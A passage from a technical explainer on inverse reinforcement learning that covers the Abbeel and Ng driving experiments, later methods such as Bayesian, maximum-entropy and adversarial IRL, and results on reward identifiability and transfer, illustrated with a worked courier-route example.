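| 3. Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 | +0.0929 (right lane) |
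| 4. Right lane nasty: drive on the grass, return to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.1079 | −0.0666 (middle lane) |
| 5. Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.0094 | +0.8126 (middle lane) |

The demonstrators' figures correspond to shares of the 1,200 samples, so 0.0600 means 72 samples, or about seven seconds of collision in two minutes. Some policies matched their demonstrators closely. The nice driver spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane, and the apprentice spent 60.4%. The match was looser for the nasty driver, who spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the apprentice. This gap is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a close match only for a mixture of the policies, because Abbeel and Ng chose a single policy.

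### The same collisions, but different weights

Drivers 4 and 5 spent the same share of their time in collision, but driver 4 was trying to hit cars, while driver 5 stayed in the middle lane and hit whatever was there. The weights seem to reflect this difference. The collision weight is the largest of driver 4's six weights (+0.1079) and the smallest of driver 5's (+0.0094), about one eighty-sixth of driver 5's middle-lane weight. Comparing each driver's own weights is safer than comparing the two collision weights directly, because the overall scale of each driver's weights is arbitrary.

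Drivers 4 and 5 spent a similar share of the drive in collisions, but the rest of their driving distinguishes them. Driver 5 never left the middle lane, and a reward for being in that lane is enough to explain the crashes as a side effect. Driver 4 was on the grass for 71% of the drive. If all the collisions happened on the road, driver 4 was hitting another car for about a fifth of the time spent there, compared with 6% for driver 5. A reward for collisions explains that higher rate more easily than a preference for a lane does. People infer intent in this way, and this is probably the most suggestive result in the paper.

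The driving experiment is weak evidence that the algorithm had learned what the driver wanted. The theory guarantees nothing about the reward weights, and Abbeel and Ng claimed only that the values generally made intuitive sense. They had not specified a true reward for the driving task, so they could not compare the weights with the correct ones. One of them also did the driving, with the intended style in mind, and they chose the final policy by inspection. Each style had only one demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weights would have changed with another two minutes of driving.

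Some of the other weights make little sense as preferences. Driver 5's weight is −0.5099 for the right lane but only −0.0154 for the grass beside it. Taken literally, this driver dislikes the right lane 33 times as much as the grass. Yet the demonstration included no time in either place. The nasty driver also never left the road, but the weight on the left-hand grass is about 20 times as negative as the weight on the right-hand grass. For driver 4, the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the grass, yet the learned policy spends 73% of its time on the grass. This is presumably due to some of the nine unpublished weights, which all apply to distances to other cars.

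These oddities are less surprising given that the loop chooses weights to separate the demonstrator from the policies it has already found. If those policies spent much of their time in the right lane and little on the grass, a large penalty on the right lane separates them well from driver 5. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the learned reward a classifier for this reason. He imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star but the program cannot learn to do so. The classifier may then treat collecting a star as evidence that the player is human, and a program trained on it could try to collect stars and score very few points.

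The published table may also contain a copying error. Driver 3 spent 0.7058 of the time in the right lane and 0.2908 on the grass to its right, and driver 4 has the same two numbers swapped. Two drives steered by hand would be unlikely to match this exactly. The comparison between drivers 4 and 5 doesn't depend entirely on those entries, since the learned policies also had similar collision rates, 0.0569 and 0.0542.

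### Later tests on the highway

Syed and Schapire built a similar simulator in 2007, with three speeds and one feature each for collisions, leaving the road and speed. Their bad driver went as slowly as possible while trying to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method exactly reproduced this driver's 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second. For their own algorithm, they specified that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. It drove at medium speed with no collisions or off-road events. It did just as well without a demonstrator, so the improvement came from what the researchers had specified about the features.

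*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) tested a harder version of the task, with a "lawful" driver, who avoided speeding in the right lane, and an "outlaw", who sped except near police cars. Abbeel and Ng's five styles can all be expressed, at least roughly, as weighted sums of their features, but the outlaw's rule cannot. If one feature records speeding and another records a police car nearby, a weighted sum adds the same amount for speeding whether or not the police are there. Levine and colleagues' algorithm, FIRL, therefore builds new features by joining simple ones with "and", such as "speeding and near a police car". The reward can then be applied to any road on which the simple features are defined.

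The 2004 algorithm did little better than chance on this task. It mispredicted 38.6% of the lawful driver's actions, compared with 42.7% for a random baseline and 22.9% for FIRL. The lawful driver's speed averaged 2.41, compared with 2.31 for FIRL's policy and 1.05 for both the 2004 algorithm's policy and the random baseline. Levine and colleagues had included many irrelevant features, which they blamed for the failure of maximum margin planning, another method that learns a weighted sum. These features probably also explain the 2004 algorithm's poor results.

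The researchers filmed the learned policies on a stretch of highway not used in training, and the videos showed mistakes that could not be seen in the averages. One variant of maximum margin planning matched the lawful driver's average speed to three decimal places, but its policy sometimes sped in the right lane, the only thing the lawful driver avoided.

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun scored learned rewards against a known true reward, which the 2004 driving test had lacked. Their demonstration driver went as fast as possible, but never at more than double the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police car. They found the best policy for each learned reward and measured how much less true reward it earned than the optimal policy, both on the training highway and on four new ones. With features that took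 discrete values, earlier methods did reasonably well on the training highway and much worse on the new ones. A learned reward can therefore produce good driving on the training highway without capturing what the driver cared about.

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced GPIRL, which lets the reward be a nonlinear function of the features. Its advantage over other methods was largest on new highways, and it did about as well with demonstrations from people as with synthetic ones. They also ran the 2004 projection algorithm, but left it out of the main figures because other methods consistently beat it. They acknowledged choosing tasks whose rewards are hard to express as weighted sums of the features, and expected linear methods such as maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when someone already knows the right features.

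Other researchers kept using the police task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) again found that nonlinear rewards beat linear ones, and the policy learned with its own method was the least likely to speed near the police. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported only a modest improvement over the unweighted method on new highways with discrete features.

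In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim compared the learned rewards directly with the true one. They made the task less predictable by having 30% of lane and speed changes fail, and gave each algorithm 200 steps of optimal driving. GPIRL and their own method, which also joins simple features with "and", recovered rewards very similar to the true one. FIRL, which had imitated the lawful driver and the outlaw well in 2010, recovered a very different reward.

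## How do later methods settle on one reward function?

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so two algorithms can imitate the same driver about equally well and still learn different rewards. Every IRL method therefore needs a rule for choosing one, and each rule adds an assumption about the demonstrator or the task. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal.

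### The rewards that fit

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and rewards depend only on the state. Write the rewards of all the states as a list, R, and relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice is called a1 everywhere. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state after taking a in s. The value function of the demonstrator's policy then satisfies

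V = R + γP_a1 V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action leads to better next states on average:

P_a1 V ≥ P_a V for every other action a

The reward of the current state drops out of this comparison because the demonstrator receives it whichever action comes next. Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

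(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0

If every reward is zero, the left side is zero, so the condition holds whatever the demonstrator did. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that any reward that is the same in all states also satisfies it. The condition is linear in R, so adding two rewards that satisfy it, or multiplying one by a positive number, produces another that does.

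For example, a robot might have two actions, one that takes it to room 1 or keeps it there, and one that does the same for room 2. If the robot always chooses the second action, the condition reduces to R(2) ≥ R(1). The reward may be positive in room 2, negative in room 1, or zero in both, and watching the robot for longer would not show which.

### Wide gaps and few rewards

Ng and Russell chose among these rewards with two heuristics. They preferred a reward that makes the demonstrator's action much better than the next best one, and a reward that is zero in most states. Their rule picks the R that maximises

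Σ_s min_{a≠a1} [(P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and to a limit, R_max, on the size of each reward. P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. Without the limit, doubling all the rewards would double the gaps forever. The number λ sets how strongly the rule favours small and sparse rewards. A linear program, a standard and fast type of optimisation problem, can find the answer.

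In the two-room example, the gap is R(2) − R(1) in both states. The rule gives room 2 the reward R_max and room 1 the reward −R_max for any λ below 2, and gives both rooms zero for any λ above 2. It never rewards room 2 alone, although that would explain the robot's behavior just as well. The rule does settle on one reward function, but that choice depends more on the heuristics than on the robot's behavior.

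The rule did better where its assumptions suited the task. Ng and Russell tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in a single square, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) shows the estimated reward becoming simpler as λ rises. They also tested the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The true reward was −1 per step until the car reached its goal. Ng and Russell represented the reward as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, and their estimate captured the structure of the true reward. Their method for sampled demonstrations also found reasonable rewards on a continuous version of the grid.

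Zhu and colleagues revived the linear program in 2025 for psychologists and neuroscientists who want to estimate what drives an animal or a person. Most newer methods adjust the reward in small steps and can stop at different answers on different runs, which is a problem when later analyses depend on the result. On a 16 × 16 grid, Zhu and colleagues' program took 1.65 seconds and recovered a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 means the same up to scale and a random reward would score around 0. The recovered reward's optimal policy agreed with the true optimal policy in 94% of states. They also showed that once λ passes a critical value, zero reward everywhere becomes the best answer, and they suggest setting λ just below that value.

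Their program needs a demonstrator who is consistently optimal. If an animal pursues one goal and then another that conflicts with it, the all-zero reward may be the only one that fits. Zhu and colleagues handle this by cutting the demonstration into stretches and inferring a reward for each. They tested this on a simulated snake that chases one piece of food after another, but they supplied the starting point of each chase. The method is harder to apply to the courier's ten trips, because nothing marks when one goal might have replaced another.

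### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, kept the idea of a gap but made its required size depend on the alternative. A route that differs from the demonstration by one street has to score only slightly worse, while a route across the other side of town has to score much worse. In the notation of feature expectations, the method looks for small weights w such that

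w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) − ξ for every policy π

where L(π) measures how far π departs from the demonstration. The slack, ξ, lets the demonstration miss its margin at a price, so an imperfect demonstrator doesn't make the problem unsolvable. At each step a planner finds the policy that most seriously violates the inequality, and the method shifts the weights away from that policy's features and towards the demonstrator's.

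Ratliff and colleagues used it to plan routes for outdoor robots, where an engineer can easily draw a good path on a map but struggles to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of terrain. According to *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*, demonstrations that followed roads taught the planner to follow roads in new areas, and "stealthy" demonstrations taught it to keep to dense vegetation. A follow-up paper, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006), added a way to build new features during training.

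Maximum margin planning assumes that one reward makes the demonstrations clearly better than everything else. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2008) objected that there is often no such reward, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the features leave out something relevant. For example, if L is 1 for any route other than the one the courier took, and the penalty on large weights is negligible, the method gives the motorway a weight of 1 and the park a weight of 0. The park road then scores no better than the back streets, even though the courier took it three times as often.

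### A game against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire didn't try to estimate the demonstrator's reward. They treated the problem as a game in which the apprentice chooses a mixture of policies, ψ, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst beside the demonstrator:

v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The weights must add up to 1 and can't be negative, so the observer has to know in advance that more of each feature is good. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, v* would be the same if the opponent had to choose first, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem. The apprentice could then take the best policy for the chosen weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's, so v* is never negative.

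The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shrinks each feature's weight according to how well that policy does on the feature compared with the demonstrator. Features on which the apprentice lags therefore gain relative weight. At the end the apprentice picks one of the policies uniformly at random.

The apprentice is sure to beat the demonstrator when v* is above zero, which requires some mixture to collect more of every feature than the demonstrator does. For the courier, taking the motorway on 65% of trips and the park road on 35% exceeds the first courier's averages by 0.05 on both features, so v* is 0.05. Even when v* is zero, the apprentice may improve on some features without losing on others. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one demonstrator always drove at top speed, never left the road and was indifferent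 to collisions. Driving faster was impossible, so v* was zero, but the apprentice drove just as fast and had 0.5 collisions per second instead of the demonstrator's 1.1.

If the observer is unsure whether a feature is good, Syed and Schapire recommend listing both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

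The opponent's best weights for the courier are (0.5, 0.5). Under these weights, a second courier would have the least to gain over the first. Guarding against that case is sensible, but the weights don't show the curious friend whether the courier prefers the motorway to the park.

### A distribution over rewards

The friend might be better served by a list of possible rewards with a probability for each. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed starting with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards before any observation, and updating it with each of the demonstrator's actions.

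The update needs a behavioural model that allows for imperfect choices. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir assume that

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a))

This describes a soft-optimal demonstrator, who chooses better actions exponentially more often, but not always. α represents the observer's confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the demonstrator comes closer to always choosing the best one. Multiplying the prior by the probabilities of all the observed actions gives the relative probability of each reward.

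To answer the friend's question, we can apply the method to the ten trips with a flat prior, which favours no weights over any others. This gives an 87.5% probability that the courier ranks the park road above the back streets, and about an 86% probability that the courier ranks the motorway above the park road. With a flat prior, neither figure depends on α.

The prior expresses the observer's other assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero if few states matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the range if the task has a few goals and many states to avoid. They also proved that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's rule returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak at zero corresponds to the rule's preference for sparse rewards. However, they advise against relying on the most probable reward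 because the distribution often has several peaks.

An apprentice that needs only one policy can use the policy that is best for the average reward. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, this policy also has the smallest expected loss over the distribution of rewards. Ramachandran and Amir estimate the average with a random walk through the possible rewards that visits more probable ones more often. Each new reward would normally require solving the MDP again, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, keeps the current optimal policy and revises it only when a step makes some other action better.

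They compared the Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had stopped learning slightly too early, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true reward and produced better policies. Neither demonstrator was optimal, so the test favoured a method that tolerates mistakes, but most tests with human demonstrators would too.

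The amount of computation Bayesian IRL requires has limited its use. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a random walk through values instead of rewards, because calculating a reward from values takes much less computation than the reverse, and compares the result with PolicyWalk on several control tasks.

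### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues returned to feature matching and asked which of the many matching behaviours to choose. They considered whole paths through the MDP. Let f_ζ be the sum of the features along a path ζ, and let f̃ be the average of these sums over the demonstrations. A probability distribution over paths matches the demonstrator if

Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃

Of the distributions that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued for this principle in 1957. Any other choice would favour some paths over others without any basis in the matched features.

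To maximise the entropy under this constraint, attach a multiplier to each feature, collect the multipliers in a vector w, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. The result is

P(ζ | w) = exp(w·f_ζ) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f_ζ) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers play the part of reward weights, since w·f_ζ is the total reward along the path. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

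The same weights also maximise the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

ℓ(w) = w·f̃ − ln Z(w)

and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

∇ℓ(w) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | w) f_ζ

The first term is the demonstrator's average features and the second is the model's. If the demonstrator uses the motorway more than the model predicts, the motorway's weight goes up. When the two averages match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the return applies here too. In a deterministic MDP, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is a global maximum, so small uphill steps lead to the best fit from any starting point.

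There are far too many paths to list in a real road network. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working in two passes:

1. Starting from the ends of the paths and moving backwards, add up the exponentiated rewards of everything that can follow each action. An action's share of the total for its state is its probability.
2. Starting from the initial state and moving forwards, use those probabilities to compute how often the model visits each state.
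3. Multiply the visits by the features to get the model's averages, compare them with f̃, and adjust the weights.

The loop produces a single policy that chooses actions at random with the right probabilities, whereas Abbeel and Ng's loop produced a set of policies to mix.

Because the maximum-entropy model spreads probability over whole paths, it also gives equally good paths equal probability, which the Bayesian model does not always do. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first road. In the Bayesian model, a driver is equally likely to choose each of the equally good roads at a junction, and so takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. These proportions can change on the return trip, because the roads branch in different places. The maximum-entropy model gives each route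 a probability of one third in both directions.

### The courier's weights

For the courier, each route is a complete path, so Z = 1 + exp(w₁) + exp(w₂). The model must give the back streets a probability of 0.1, which means 1/Z = 0.1 and Z = 10. The motorway's 0.6 then requires exp(w₁) = 6, and the park road's 0.3 requires exp(w₂) = 3. The weights are

w₁ = ln 6 ≈ 1.79 and w₂ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

and they reproduce the 6:3:1 split exactly. The gradient would get there in small steps. With both weights at zero, the model takes each route a third of the time, and the gap is (0.27, −0.03). The first step therefore raises the motorway's weight and slightly lowers the park's, which starts to recover once the motorway has drawn trips away from the other two.

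Each method produces different weights from the same ten trips. The weights are on different scales, so only their signs and order can be compared across rows.

| Method | Motorway | Park | What the weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every observed trip is optimal | 0 | 0 | Any mix of routes |
| Maximum margin planning | 1 | 0 | Motorway every time |
| Syed and Schapire's game | 0.5 | 0.5 | Motorway or park road |
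| Bayesian average (flat prior, α = 1) | 2.28 | 1.50 | 64% motorway, 29% park road, 7% back streets |
| Maximum entropy | 1.79 | 1.10 | 60% motorway, 30% park road, 10% back streets |

The Bayesian averages are larger than the maximum-entropy weights because one trip is weak evidence about the back streets, and the courier might dislike them much more than that trip suggests.

Feature matching used the same two averages and could recover only w = 0 as a reward under which the observed mix was optimal. The noise assumption changes this by treating frequencies as strengths of preference, so if the courier takes one route twice as often as another, the courier values it ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more. The trip through the back streets can then be worse than the others, as long as it is good enough to happen one time in ten. The noise assumption does not come from the data. An observer who thought the courier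 was varying the route to avoid boredom would have no reason to convert the proportions into weights this way.

Economists had reached the same formula but explained the odd trip differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the courier picks the best route every time, but each route's score includes a random amount that the observer can't see, such as the effect of that morning's roadworks. If these amounts follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are the same. An observer therefore can't tell from the ten trips whether taking the back streets was a mistake or the right choice.

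The weights depend on the available routes as well as the ones taken. Suppose the fourth route, D, which uses the motorway and passes the park, had been open all along and the courier had never taken it. The averages would still be (0.6, 0.3), but the maximum-entropy weights would become 0.41 and −0.85. The park's weight turns negative because a courier who liked both features ought to have liked D. These weights also predict that D gets 18% of trips, when it got none, which suggests that the two features don't describe the courier well.

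An action that never occurs can also push the weights to infinity. If the courier had only the three original routes and took the motorway seven times, the park road three times and the back streets never, no finite weights would give the back streets a probability of zero. Allowing some uncertainty in the measured averages solves this. Ziebart and colleagues note that this amounts to penalising the absolute size of the weights, much like the penalty Ng and Russell used.

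### When chance decides the outcome

The formula for path probabilities is exact only when each action has one possible result. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied exp(w·f_ζ) by the probability of the path's transitions. They described this as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour.

When outcomes are partly random, the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose a courier can take a safe road with a reward of 1 or a shortcut that floods half the time, with a reward of 2 when dry and −100 when flooded. The safe road scores e¹ ≈ 2.72, the dry shortcut ½e² ≈ 3.69, and the flooded shortcut almost zero. After the scores are scaled to sum to 1, the model predicts that the courier will take the shortcut and find it dry on 58% of trips. No courier could expect to do so on more than 50%, and one who always took the shortcut would lose 49 per trip on average.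 Gleave and Toyer explain the error with a similar example. The formula treats good luck as something the demonstrator can choose in return for a small fixed deduction from the reward, here ln 2.

Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by maximising causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices and leaves out the randomness in what happens next:

H = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

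Maximising H while matching the discounted feature expectations gives a softened version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

This version replaces the usual maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is close to the maximum when one action is far better than the rest. It accounts for chance by averaging over next states, as ordinary planning does. In the flooding example, the shortcut's value is −49 and the safe road's is 1, so the model almost never predicts the shortcut. The gradient is still the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the model's, and the two versions agree when transitions are deterministic.

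The likelihood doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features, so the reward can be a neural network instead. The matching argument no longer applies, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice. Solving the soft Bellman equation after every change to the reward still takes a lot of computation. Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) avoids this by estimating the model's side of the gradient from sampled runs. It corrects for the runs coming from a slightly outdated policy, and improves that policy only a little between reward updates.

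### A learned discriminator

Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, drops the list of features. If every state-action pair had its own feature, the feature expectations would be the expected discounted number of visits to each pair, and a policy that matched them all would act just like the demonstrator in every state the demonstrator visits. Matching so many numbers exactly is impossible with only a few demonstrations, so GAIL measures the mismatch with a classifier.

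The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images, say, and another tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the image generator. The classifier, or discriminator, looks at a state and an action and outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that they came from the demonstrator. As Rawat and Rust set it out, the two networks solve

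min_π max_D E_demonstrator[ln D(s, a)] + E_π[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) is the causal entropy again. Training alternates between improving the discriminator on fresh samples and using reinforcement learning to move the policy towards actions with a high D. This needs sample runs in the environment but no table of transition probabilities.

If d_E and d_π are the demonstrator's and the policy's visit frequencies, the best possible discriminator is D = d_E / (d_E + d_π). If a second courier starts by taking each route a third of the time, D is 0.64 for the motorway, 0.47 for the park road and 0.23 for the back streets. The motorway earns the highest reward, so the courier takes it more often. Once the courier's proportions match the demonstrator's 6:3:1, D is 0.5 for every route.

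Like the weights in Abbeel and Ng's loop, the discriminator D finds whatever still distinguishes the apprentice from the demonstrator. When training succeeds, no difference remains, and a reward based on D is the same everywhere. GAIL therefore learns a policy but not a reward function. Adversarial IRL, which followed in 2018, gives the discriminator a special structure so that a usable reward remains after training.

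### Use in 2025 and 2026

Maximum-entropy IRL has probably led to more later methods than any other approach. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called its causal version the most popular formulation of IRL, and several of the newer estimators that Rawat and Rust review are based on the soft Bellman equation. One of them, GLADIUS (Kang and colleagues, 2025), fits separate neural networks to the value of each action and to the expected value of the next state. It then discounts the second value and subtracts it from the first to get the reward, without needing the transition probabilities. Google has used IRL to recommend routes, and in 2026 Lee and colleagues applied adversarial IRL to readers of serialised fiction.

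Zhu and colleagues' 2025 program still uses Ng and Russell's rule for small problems. Maximum margin planning is at least still taught. Oh's *Maximum Margin Planning Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides for a 2026 robotics course at Seoul National University, covers both methods.

Kang and colleagues criticise GAIL and other visit-matching methods for leaving the value of an action undetermined in states where the demonstrator never took it. GLADIUS determines these values by assuming that the observer already knows the reward of one action in every state.

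## Can the demonstrator's reward be identified, and does it hold in a new environment?

GLADIUS relies on outside knowledge to choose a reward, and the other methods rely on their own assumptions. How much a wrong choice matters depends on where the observer will use the reward. For example, the driver keeps right because her exit is coming up. An observer who thinks she likes the right-hand lane will predict her driving correctly until she reaches a road with exits on the left.

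A reward is identifiable if the data determine it up to changes that never affect which behaviour is best. Some of the ambiguity in IRL is of this harmless kind, and some causes problems only when the environment changes.

### Constants and scale

Adding the same number c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ). With γ = 0.5, an extra 10 per step adds 20 to every policy's return and leaves their order unchanged, so an observer can't detect the constant from behaviour and an apprentice doesn't need it. The one exception is a task that the demonstrator can end early, because an extra 10 per step would be a reason to keep going.

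Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the behaviour of a demonstrator who always takes the best action, but it does change that of a soft-optimal demonstrator. For example, doubling the courier's maximum-entropy weights raises the predicted share of motorway trips from 60% to 78%. The observed proportions therefore determine the reward's scale, but only if the observer knows how noisy the courier's choices are. Otherwise the observer can't distinguish a courier with weak preferences who seldom errs from one with strong preferences who often errs.

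### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious change in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. In each state the agent gains that state's potential and pays back the discounted potential of the next one. Over a whole run, the added terms are

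[Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁)] + γ[Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)] + γ²[Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₃)] + … = Φ(s₀)

Everything after the first term cancels, so every policy's return from s₀ rises by the same Φ(s₀) and the best policy stays the best. This change is called potential shaping, and engineers sometimes use it because earlier feedback can speed up learning. It can also move reward from a goal to the steps leading there without changing the behaviour, so an observer can't tell from the behaviour alone where the reward lies.

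A small example shows the danger. From a starting state, the action "right" leads to state R and "left" leads to state L, and the run ends there. The true reward is 1 in R and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.5. A second reward gives 0.5 for choosing "right" and nothing in R. This is the true reward shaped by a potential of −1 in R and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose the two actions swap destinations.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
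|---|---|---|
| Return of "right", original environment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Return of "left", original environment | 0 | 0 |
| Return of "right", after the swap | 0 | 0.5 |
| Return of "left", after the swap | 0.5 | 0 |

Before the swap, a soft-optimal demonstrator with a noise level of 1 goes right 62% of the time under either reward. After the swap, the true reward favours "left", but the shaped reward still favours "right". The shaping formula depends on the transition probabilities through the expected potential of the next state, so a bonus that was harmless under the old probabilities makes the shaped reward favour the wrong action under the new ones.

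### What behaviour in one environment reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that a soft-optimal demonstrator's reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping, if the observer sees that demonstrator in a single environment. Such a demonstrator chooses actions with probability π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ), where λ is the noise level and Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Rearranging gives

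R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

An observer can measure the first term by counting actions. The other two terms are potential shaping, with the value function V as the potential. Cao and colleagues showed that any function of the state can take the place of V. Each choice gives exactly one reward, and the observed policy is soft-optimal for all of these rewards, so an observer cannot infer anything about V from the behaviour.

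A policy doesn't contain enough information to determine the reward. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers, which is n too few. Cao and colleagues tried to recover the rewards in a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave their program the exact policy and transition probabilities and ran it from six random starting points. The learned rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. More demonstrations could not have helped, because the program already had the exact policy.

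Knowing the reward of one action in every state supplies exactly the n missing numbers, which is why GLADIUS requires it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) calls this the anchor-action assumption and traces it to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Kang also proves that soft-optimal IRL matches the economists' model for whole sequences of choices, so economists face the same ambiguity.

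These ambiguities do not matter to an apprentice that will work in the demonstrator's environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that all rewards that fit a soft-optimal demonstrator rank all policies in the same order in that environment. The result also holds for the demonstrator that Ramachandran and Amir assumed in their Bayesian method, and for rewards that depend on the next state. That dependence adds another ambiguity, because an observer can shift reward between an action's possible outcomes as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

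An optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour generally determines which policies are best but not how the others compare, so an apprentice who can't manage the best policy can't reliably identify the second best. Even the set of best policies is uncertain if the demonstrator uses only some of several equally good actions, because an unused action might be just as good or much worse.

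### How badly transfer can fail

The swap in the example changed the result of every action, but much smaller changes can cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how much an agent could lose by pursuing one instead of the other. If the transition probabilities change between learning a reward and using it, the rewards that fit the original behaviour include some that are the maximum distance of 1 apart in the new environment. This is true however small the change is, even if it affects only one state.

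One example is a grid on which the agent slips. Choosing "right" moves it right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other three actions slip in the same way. One reward function gives +1 for any move that ends further right. A second gives −1 for a move straight right and +2 for either diagonal. Both average +1 for choosing "right". If moves to the left get the opposite values, the two reward functions predict identical behaviour on the slippery grid. Once the agent stops slipping, the first makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

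Skalse and Abate proved the same for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. In the left-right example, even a tiny change can do this. Suppose the reward is 50 for choosing "right" and −99 in R. With γ = 0.5, the return for "right" is 50 − 49.5 = 0.5, the same as under the true reward. With γ = 0.51, it is 50 − 50.49 = −0.49, and "left" becomes the better choice.

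These theorems describe the worst case, which involves strange rewards. For example, a reward of 50 that a later penalty of 99 almost exactly cancels is a poor guess at what anyone wants. Skalse and Abate note that better guarantees may be possible if the observer correctly expects a simple or sparse reward. But the extra confidence comes from that expectation, since the strange rewards fit the behaviour just as well.

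### Rewards that depend on states alone

One such expectation is that the demonstrator cares about where they end up, not which action gets them there. This rules out a bonus for choosing "right", so the only remaining explanation for the observed behaviour is that R gives 1 more reward than L. That explanation still holds after the swap.

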